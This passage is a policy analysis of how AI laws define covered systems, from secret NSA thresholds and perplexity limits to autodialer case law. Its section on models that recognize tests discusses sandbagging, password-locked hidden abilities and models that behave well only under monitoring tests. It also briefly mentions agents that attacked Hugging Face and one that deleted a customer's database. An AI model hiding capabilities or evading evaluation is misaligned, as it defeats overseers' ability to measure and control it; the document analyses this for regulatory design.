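Secrecy makes the threshold hard to design around. Nvidia could design chips to stay under the export limit because the limit was public. A developer that does not know which hacking tasks the NSA uses cannot train a model to fail just those tasks. It could make the model worse at hacking in general, but that would remove much of the danger. Publishing the tasks might also show attackers which abilities the government considers most useful.

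This means a developer cannot tell on its own whether its model is covered. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* notes that the only way to find out is to engage with the government. That is easy for OpenAI, which has long had an agreement to let government experts test its models, but harder for a start-up or a foreign university. The consequences are most serious for developers who publish their models for anyone to download, since they cannot recall a model if they learn after release that it exceeded the threshold.

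Allowing developers to ask whether a model is covered also makes it harder to keep the threshold secret. Suppose a company has its own hacking test, scored from 0 to 100, which ranks models much as the NSA's does. It submits a version that scores 50 and learns that it is covered, then one that scores 25 and learns that it is not. Each answer halves the range of possible thresholds, so after seven answers the company knows the threshold to within a point (100/2⁷ ≈ 0.8). The NSA could prevent this by limiting the number of requests or by changing its tests, though changing them would make its decisions less predictable.

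Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It proposes that research centers such as MITRE, which already work for the government in secure facilities, assess the tests while federal agencies keep the final decision. This would add a check while keeping the tasks secret, but it would not give developers a way to appeal. The order also expressly creates no rights enforceable in court against the government.

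### A voluntary scheme

The order asks the developer of a covered model to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license. Developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, according to Breaking Defense (2026), but the order gives the agency no new power to demand an unreleased model. If a developer refuses, the NSA may be able to test the model only after release. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers refuse to take part or if the criteria are too narrow.

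Nobody outside the government and the companies it has briefed can judge how large those gaps are. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework for the scheme was ready by its August 1 deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it. It was still unpublished on October 13, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

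Conner argues in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CSIS says the directive blocked access by non-US citizens, and Conner reports that the public lost access to both models. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration reportedly approved a broad launch in July.

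These events are good evidence that the government can delay a release, and a company that remembers them may hesitate to refuse a request. They are weaker evidence about the new definition, because they came before the framework was finished and the controls on Anthropic relied on export law. If the government can restrict a model under other powers, a developer gains little protection from knowing that its model falls below the NSA's threshold.

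### How AI companies define dangerous research ability

The leading AI companies also have policies that require stronger safeguards when their models reach certain capabilities. The three leading American developers originally included autonomy among these. OpenAI's 2023 policy had a category for "model autonomy", Google DeepMind's 2024 framework covered models that could rent hardware and run copies of themselves, and Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned low-level autonomous capabilities. The companies later gave more weight to whether a model can do AI research, since a model that speeds up the development of its successors could bring every other danger sooner.

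| Policy | Ability that triggers safeguards | Main evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Can "fully automate" an entry-level remote researcher's work | Tests and a written capability report | Chief executive and a responsible scaling officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Equals giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Automated tests and closer expert study | Company leadership, advised by a safety group |
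| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI, at similar cost | Early-warning tests | Internal governance bodies |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Compresses two years of past AI progress into one | Observed and expected progress | Anthropic |

OpenAI also had a higher threshold for fully automated AI research, and Google DeepMind had a second one for a substantial acceleration of AI progress. In every case, the company that built the model decides whether it meets the definition, much as New York employers decide whether their hiring tools need an audit.

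Anthropic has changed its wording most often. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy tied each capability level to safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026, with a new threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1. It has since changed the threshold again, and the table of contents of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D".

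### A model that is good at half the job

These differences in wording matter a lot when a model is excellent at some research tasks and poor at others. Suppose a researcher spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week programming and watching experiments, and the other 16 choosing experiments and interpreting results. If a model makes the first part ten times faster and doesn't help with the second, the same work takes 24/10 + 16 = 18.4 hours, so the researcher is about 2.2 times as productive.

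AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor than research work does, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. A simple assumption is that the rate of progress is proportional to √(L × C), where L is the amount of research work and C is the computing power available. If C stays the same and L rises by a factor of 2.2, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the model did its part of the job instantly, L would rise by a factor of 40/16 = 2.5, and progress would be about 1.6 times as fast.

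| Definition | Does the uneven model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Fully automates an entry-level researcher | No, if the job includes interpreting results |
| Fully automates any research team | No |
| Equals a mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher | Arguably |
| Doubles researchers' productivity | Yes |
| Doubles the rate of AI progress | No |

"Fully automate" works like a conjunctive list, because the model must be able to do every task in the job. A company could treat a model that did 95% of a researcher's work as below the threshold. The job may also change as the model improves. If new employees do only what the model cannot, no model will ever fully automate an entry-level job as the company then defines it. OpenAI and Anthropic reduce this problem by using fixed baselines. OpenAI compares the help its researchers get with their situation in 2024, and Anthropic compares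 progress with that of 2018 to 2024.

A definition based on the rate of progress avoids arguments about which tasks belong to a job, but that rate is difficult to measure. In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, with unusually good access to confidential evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can see METR's main conclusions but cannot check them properly.

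According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in a November 10 securities filing that it had determined it met its threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published a document saying that its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the document concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

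Deciding in advance makes sense if safeguards take months to build, because a company that waits until progress has visibly doubled will finish them too late. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a test result, and a company could just as freely predict that its next model will stay below the threshold. The filing was also part of a prospectus, where a company has reasons both to warn investors about risks and to impress them with its progress.

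### Limits based on perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". This measure does not require a comparison with a human job. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

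*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as their shared measure, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ". They wanted the first limit to depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. They did not say where to set that limit, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one did not.

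Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n,

and its perplexity is e^L. For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A lower score is better.

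OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss scores for 13 of the company's models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's researchers calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

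Unlike a training compute total, perplexity reflects improvements in training methods. For this reason, a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it a much better basis for limits than compute alone. A fixed perplexity limit would therefore be more likely to cover the efficient Claude models that California's definition misses.

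Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss, though an excellent research tool, has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning.

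OpenAI's own figures support Kaplan. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also differed little in loss, while the larger GPT-4.5 did clearly better on that measure. A limit on loss set between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 would have stopped GPT-4.5 in early 2025 but allowed the more capable GPT-5.2 later that year.

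A perplexity limit would also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could avoid the limit by making a model more capable at that stage, which the limit would not cover. California's definition is better in this respect because it counts the compute used for reinforcement learning.

A perplexity limit would give developers a reason to make their models look worse on tests. One crude method is to mix a model's predictions with random guesses. If the guesses make up 10% of the mixture, the loss rises by up to −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, which would undo about eight months of improvement at OpenAI's recent rate. The developer could restore the original model after the test by removing the guesses. An inspector with full access could detect this particular trick, but OpenAI's proposal doesn't name an inspector.

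Even honest companies would be difficult to compare, because developers divide text into tokens in different ways and loss is an average per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 600 on a passage, but one divides it into 400 tokens and the other into 300. Their losses per token are 1.5 and 2.0, and their perplexities about 4.5 and 7.4, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but the results would still depend on the choice of text, since a model trained mostly on code will predict OpenAI's code better than one trained mostly on conversation.

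It is harder to decide what a particular score means for safety. According to Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's scale. A regulator can set a limit at a loss of 0.5, but needs other evidence to know whether a model with that score can hack a bank or evade monitoring. Pachocki seems to have recognized this, since Kaplan describes the proposed limits as based on "loss and other measurements".

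### Models that recognize a test

The other measurements will mostly be tests of what a model can do, and these become less reliable if the model can tell it is being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given a random pair with one transcript of each kind, the best model rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

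A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily perform differently on it. But van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that developers could prompt or train models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while performing normally on other tests. Some of their models revealed the hidden ability only after receiving a password. The researchers produced this behavior deliberately, but a model might also learn it by accident during training, or a developer might have a reason to want it. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledges as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that awareness of evaluations "may be more prevalent than we believe".

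A small effect can be enough to move a model across a threshold. Suppose a law covers models that succeed at 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and a model can really do 60%. If it recognizes a fraction r of the tasks as tests and succeeds at only 30% of those, its score is

0.6(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.6 − 0.3r.

The score falls below 50% once the model recognizes more than a third of the tasks. It can also be low because testers failed to give the model good instructions or tools. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model meets a capability definition, but a low score is only weak evidence that it does not.

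The NSA's secrecy does not prevent a model from recognizing a test, because the model may recognize that a task is artificial without having seen it before. Altman and Brockman want to base the first limit on tests of whether people can monitor a model. These tests are especially vulnerable, because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will look easier to monitor than it is. Training compute does not have this weakness, because a model's behavior during a test cannot change how many operations its training took.

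Testers can measure a model's real ability more accurately by first training it further on tasks similar to those in the test, which often brings out abilities that ordinary instructions do not. The European Commission could require this training when a provider contests the presumption of systemic risk. The provider's case depends on showing that its model is weak, so the Commission should accept low scores only with evidence that testers tried hard to raise them.

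## How courts and drafters correct a faulty list

Legislators can repair a faulty definition by adding an exclusion, changing a number or letting an official designate what it covers. Courts can only interpret the existing words. American judges spent years on the definition of an autodialer in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which covered too much, and their narrower reading left it covering too little.

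The Act defines an "automatic telephone dialing system" as equipment with the "capacity" to store or produce the phone numbers it will call, "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. Telemarketers then used such machines to call numbers at random or in order. The calls could reach emergency services or occupy every line of a business with sequential numbers. Congress therefore prohibited autodialed calls to cell phones and certain other lines without the recipient's consent. A recipient can claim $500 for each violation, or up to $1,500 if the caller acted knowingly.

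### How a smartphone became an autodialer

In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, decided that a device's "capacity" included what it could do after someone added software. Almost any smartphone therefore met the definition, because it can run an app that generates random numbers and dials them.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected this reading in *ACA International v. FCC* in March 2018. It observed that a person could break federal law just by texting a party invitation to a new acquaintance who had not agreed to receive messages. The court found it unreasonable to read a law about telemarketers as covering most American adults. (Uber took the opposite approach to a similar word when it argued that its test cars were not yet "capable" of driving unmonitored.)

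The ruling set aside the FCC's interpretation without replacing it, so other courts had to interpret the definition themselves. In September 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that a device was an autodialer if it could store numbers and dial them automatically, even if it had no number generator. A dispute over Facebook's security alerts then became the test case. Noah Duguid had never had a Facebook account, but he kept receiving texts warning him that someone had logged in to his account. Facebook's system had sent them automatically to a number stored in its database.

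The court had to decide whether "using a random or sequential number generator" applied to both "store" and "produce" or only to "produce". Duguid applied it only to "produce", so his reading covers any device that can store and dial numbers, including an ordinary smartphone. Facebook applied it to both verbs, so its reading excludes the smartphone, which doesn't use such a generator to store or produce numbers.

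All nine Supreme Court justices sided with Facebook in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). The majority relied on a presumption that a phrase at the end of a list applies to the whole list, and on the comma before the phrase. It also warned that Duguid's reading would "take a chainsaw" to problems for which Congress had chosen a scalpel. Justice Alito agreed with the result but doubted the grammatical argument. He pointed out that nobody reads "On Saturday, he relaxes and exercises vigorously" to mean that he relaxes vigorously. Readers interpret such sentences by what makes sense, which in a statute depends partly on the rule's purpose.

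### The dialers that fell outside

| Equipment | FCC's 2015 reading | Ninth Circuit's reading | Supreme Court's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that dials random numbers | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Ordinary smartphone | Covered | Covered, according to the Supreme Court | Not covered, unless "capacity" includes apps it could run |
| Facebook's login alerts | Probably covered | Covered | Not covered |

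The ruling protected smartphone owners, but it also freed companies that send automated messages to millions of numbers on a list. In *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, Shanor calls the number generator obsolescent. A marketer with a customer database has little reason to dial at random, so the definition now requires a feature most marketers don't need.

Duguid had warned of a "torrent of robocalls". The Supreme Court replied that the Act separately prohibits many calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. That prohibition didn't help Marina Soliman. In December 2016, the sandwich chain Subway texted her an offer of free potato chips. She replied "STOP", and Subway confirmed that it had unsubscribed her, but it texted her again four days later.

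Soliman argued that Subway's system did use a number generator, because software picked numbers from the stored list using a random or sequential formula. A footnote in *Duguid* gave this argument some support, with its example of a device that used a random number generator to decide the order in which to call numbers on an existing list. Judge Chin (2024), in *Soliman v. Subway Franchisee Advert. Fund Tr., Ltd*, rejected the argument for the Second Circuit. He reasoned that "number" in the Act means a telephone number, so the generator must create the telephone numbers themselves. Three other appeals courts had reached the same conclusion, though some trial courts had not. The Second Circuit also upheld the dismissal of Soliman's claim under the Act's artificial-voice provision, which the trial court had thought did not apply to texts.

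Chin also reasoned that texting a list of customers does not cause the harms that worried Congress when it passed the Act, because such a list is unlikely to include a fire station or a business's consecutive lines. But that conclusion depends on how broadly one describes the Act's purpose. EPIC (2024), a privacy group that supported Soliman's request for a rehearing, described the restriction as protection from automated mass calling, which it called a nuisance and an invasion of privacy. On that description, the restriction should prevent messages like Subway's second text.

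Florida's legislature made a similar correction faster. Its telemarketing law restricted any "automated system for the selection or dialing" of telephone numbers. According to Mondaq's *Florida Significantly Narrows the FTSA*, plaintiffs' lawyers took this to cover every system that could do either automatically. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to telephone solicitation* (2023) changed "or" to "and", so a system must now do both to be covered. A company can now fall outside the definition if an employee chooses the 50,000 customers its software will text.

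The same amendment lets people sue over marketing texts only if they reply "STOP" and the texts continue more than 15 days later. The second text Soliman received came too soon to qualify. But this test depends on what the sender did, so a company cannot avoid it by changing its software.

Weeks after *ACA International*, a federal court in Nevada held that a system in which people clicked on each recipient was not an autodialer, according to The Regulatory Review's *Federal Appeals Court Calls Off Agency’s Robocall Ruling* (2018). The developer of the coding agent that needs a person's approval for every step could make the same argument, since no command runs until someone clicks. But the comparison is weak, because the people using the calling system chose whom to call, whereas the agent's user usually accepts a command that the agent chose. A definition modeled on Florida's, covering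 software that "selects and executes" commands, would apply to the agent even though a person approves each command.

### Defining the causes of a risk

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argues that laws should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to set their scope. He thinks a legal definition should avoid over- and under-inclusion and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible, and he finds that existing definitions of AI fail the most important of these requirements. He proposes that legislators first name the risk they want to reduce, then define its main sources, which could be technical approaches such as reinforcement learning, applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as physically interacting with the environment.

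The risk from software that can damage a computer system might come from its ability to run commands that change or delete live data. The coding agent has that ability whether or not a person approves each step, so adding an approval prompt would not take it out of scope. The law could still treat real approval as a safeguard and reduce the developer's other duties.

Schuett's approach depends on legislators knowing what causes a harm before it happens. Before July 2026, a drafter worried about hacking would probably have listed the ability to find software flaws, but might not have thought of agents coordinating through a message board, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. A source of risk is also an attribute, so it has counterexamples too. For example, a ten-line backup script can delete live data, just as an agent can. Covering the script is less of a problem here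 than in a definition of AI, because a faulty script can destroy a database as thoroughly as an agent can. But a duty designed for agents could be far too heavy for the script's author.

### Judging conduct case by case

Casey and Lemley would regulate what someone does instead of what kind of thing does it. Where the law must distinguish robots from other things, they want courts to decide case by case, guided by six functional criteria, a method they call "Turing's Razor". If a definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and keep it short-term.

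A rule on conduct might make a company liable if its software destroys a customer's data without permission. It would apply to the coding agent, with or without an approval prompt, and to the backup script. A court could then examine how much review the approval involved. If a user approved 400 commands at an average of nine seconds each, the court might give those approvals little weight. It might give them substantial weight if the user had rewritten a third of the commands.

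Deciding case by case works badly for duties that apply before any harm occurs. Before releasing a product, a company has to know whether it must register or test it, and at that point there is no conduct to judge. Deciding this way can also be slow and uneven, as the autodialer cases show. Before *Duguid*, three federal appeals courts had accepted the broad reading and three had rejected it, so the same automated text could be illegal in New York and legal in Chicago.

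Courts may not want to make these judgments either. Duguid had suggested defining an autodialer as a device that can dial without human intervention, which would have excluded ordinary phones. The Supreme Court answered that all devices need some human intervention, and declined to decide "how much automation is too much". Under Turing's Razor, judges would regularly face such questions.

Casey and Lemley's preference for regulators has also become harder to follow in the United States. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes. In June 2025 it held that trial courts hearing private claims under the 1991 Act need not accept the FCC's reading. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, but an agency that merely interprets a vague one can be less sure that courts will agree.

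### Weighing attributes together

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, proposed a different repair in 2024 for the EU's definition of an AI system. It would weigh three factors:

- how much data or specialist knowledge went into developing the system;
- how far the system creates new know-how;
- how far its outputs are formally indeterminate, as when a person doing the same task would have to use discretion.

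No factor is decisive alone, and a high value on one can make up for a low value on another.

Suppose a regulator scored each factor from 0 to 2 and covered any system with a total of at least 3. A thermostat would score 0. The logistic regression that decides housing benefits might get 1 for its 20,000 past claims, 1 for the weights it derived from them and 1 for replacing an official's discretion, so it would just be covered. A company whose system scored well above 3 could not avoid coverage by removing a single attribute. The coding agent might score 6, and adding an approval prompt would not change that, because no factor concerns who approves the output.

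But people can weigh the same facts differently. If a second inspector thought 20,000 claims too few to deserve a point, the benefit system would score 2 and fall outside the law. Published examples would reduce such disagreements. But if a regulator fixes the points and the threshold precisely, companies can design around them, as New York employers can by changing how much weight they give a hiring score. The factors also help decide only what counts as AI. They do not distinguish a coding agent from a chatbot that writes equally good programs but cannot run them.

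### Grading agents instead of defining them

In 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed profiling AI agents on four dimensions, which are autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment), goal complexity, and generality. A profile does not require anyone to decide whether a system is an agent. The grades below are rough illustrations.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
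|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Chess program | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Coding agent | High | High | High | Medium |
| Coding agent with approval | Low | High | High | Medium |

A legislature could attach a different duty to each dimension. It might require activity logs from any system with high efficacy, and an emergency stop only if autonomy is also high. The agent with an approval prompt would then have to keep logs but would not need an emergency stop. Its developer would still gain something by adding the prompt, but much less than by escaping a conjunctive definition altogether.

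Kevin Feng and colleagues focus on autonomy and grade it in five levels by the user's role, which goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The coding agent seems to belong at the fourth level because the user approves its actions, but it asks for approval at every step. An agent at that level would normally ask only when it met an obstacle or wanted to do something consequential. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. That is useful to engineers, but it creates a problem familiar from cars, where a manufacturer can keep a very capable system at level 2 by telling the driver to watch the road.

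Rules based on grades also need a cutoff. A company either has to keep logs or does not, so someone must decide where high efficacy begins, and developers can aim just below that point. Finer grades describe a system more accurately but are harder to use. Five grades on each of four dimensions produce 5⁴ = 625 possible profiles, and no legislature will write rules for each. Profiles are probably most useful to a regulator that already supervises a system and has to decide how closely to watch it.

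### Scoring the definitions

Drafters could choose between these methods more confidently if they could test a definition before enacting it. Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024), in *How VADER is your AI?*, developed a scoring framework for this purpose. They compare a definition with a set of examples, some of which are AI techniques, some other computing and some from outside computing altogether. The definition should satisfy seven premises:

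1. It names no technology that may become obsolete.
2. It does not favor or harm particular sectors of the market.
3. Its technical terms are unambiguous.
4. Its terms are objective.
5. It excludes work from fields outside computing.
6. It excludes computing that is not AI.
7. It includes all AI techniques.

A definition that violates premise 2, 5 or 6 poses a "critical risk". One that violates only other premises needs revision, and one that violates none is appropriate for regulation.

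They rated none of the seven definitions appropriate. They found a critical risk in five: both OECD definitions, President Biden's 2023 executive order, an American bill on algorithmic accountability and a British bill. They judged that the other two, the EU's 2021 proposal and a Brazilian bill, needed revision. In the paper's introduction, however, they describe a critical risk in every jurisdiction and criticize the EU's proposal for covering optimization as a whole. Such breadth should violate premise 5 and make the proposal a critical risk, so the framework does not seem to give a stable result even when its designers apply it.

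The individual counterexamples are more persuasive than the scores because anyone can check that a thermostat or a steam engine's governor fits the OECD's 2019 wording. Bezerra and colleagues think the 2023 wording has the same fault, but whether it does depends on what "infers" means. If inferring requires a system to derive its own method, as the European Commission mostly holds, a thermostat does not qualify. The score therefore depends on the scorer's interpretation as well as the drafter's words.

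The framework also ranks over-inclusion as worse than under-inclusion. A definition that omitted machine learning would need only "revision" if it had no other fault, while one that covered a steam engine would pose a critical risk. This ranking makes sense for a law with expensive duties but not for one that only requires disclosure, and the framework applies it regardless of what a law requires. The framework also does not test whether a definition can be avoided. Its AI examples are techniques, and the two coding agents use the same ones, so testing a definition against those examples would not reveal that an approval prompt could take an agent outside it.

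Bezerra and colleagues recommend adding a list of techniques that only AI uses. The EU's legislators removed a list of techniques from the AI Act, and a new list would need regular updating to keep satisfying premise 7. A more useful test set would be specific to each law and contain systems the law must cover, systems it must not cover, and versions of the covered systems that a developer had altered to escape the law.

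In March 2026, Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, published *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook that compares definitions of AI without scoring them. Cavello, Garcia and Tursman assume that no single definition is correct and that each should suit its legal context. They sort definitions into four families, descended from the 2019 defense authorization act, the OECD's recommendation, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 (an American bill) and the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. From interviews with legislative staff and other background conversations, they found that drafters often reuse wording from laws with very different goals, and that few people can see the assumptions that come with it.

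A family tree can show where a phrase came from and what changed when someone copied it, but not whether the phrase works, because legislators may copy a bad definition as readily as a good one. The handbook's assessments of each definition are expert opinions, which readers have to judge on their merits.

After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the OECD's definition needed revising to cover generated content. Garcia and Tursman note that the Algorithmic Accountability Act's definition did not, because it depended on a system's role in decisions and not on its technology. In his closing essay, Garcia suggests that some laws motivated by AI should not mention AI at all, and he recommends asking whether a law's objectives depend on covering AI as such. A law about damage to computer systems probably doesn't need to single out AI. A rule about any software with permission to delete a customer's data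 would cover both coding agents, and would still apply if developers replaced language models with something else. But Garcia accepts that some laws need a definition, and a law meant to slow the development of the most capable models is clearly one of them.

### Looking at the purpose of a design

Many countries have a general anti-avoidance clause in their tax law to deal with people who arrange their affairs to fall just outside a rule. In the United Kingdom, the clause lets the authorities cancel a tax advantage if obtaining it was a main purpose of an arrangement and the arrangement was abusive. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, has a narrower clause that forbids a company to split its services to stay below the Act's numerical thresholds.

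A law on AI agents could similarly disregard any feature, division or description if one of its main purposes was to take a system outside the definition while leaving it able to do the same work. The clause would apply to a developer that split a system into a planner and a runner to avoid the definition. A similar clause in the chip rule could have covered Nvidia's A800 without a year's wait for the rule to be revised.

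Such a clause makes the law less predictable, because whether a product is covered can depend on why someone built it that way. Suppose two companies add identical approval prompts to identical coding agents. One acts after an agent deleted a customer's database, while the other's internal emails show that its lawyers wanted to avoid registration. The clause would disregard only the second company's prompt, although both protect users equally well. Most companies will have mixed motives, and careful ones will write down the respectable one. Some may even hesitate to add a useful safeguard in case a regulator calls it avoidance.

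Britain limits the uncertainty by requiring the tax authority to obtain an independent panel's opinion before it acts, and to prove that the arrangement is abusive. An AI regulator could do the same, and could offer rulings in advance. It could also judge an approval prompt by its effect instead of the motive for adding it, and disregard the prompt unless the people using it catch harmful commands. An inspector could test this by inserting a few such commands and counting how many the users reject. Both companies would then get the same answer if their users were equally careful.

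An anti-avoidance clause would have done little to help Duguid or Soliman. Facebook sent alerts to stored numbers that, as far as it knew, belonged to its users, and Subway texted people who had signed up for offers. Neither company needed a number generator, so neither had to remove one to escape the law. When ordinary technical change makes a listed attribute obsolete, no one has avoided the law, and only a new definition can bring systems without that attribute back under the rule.
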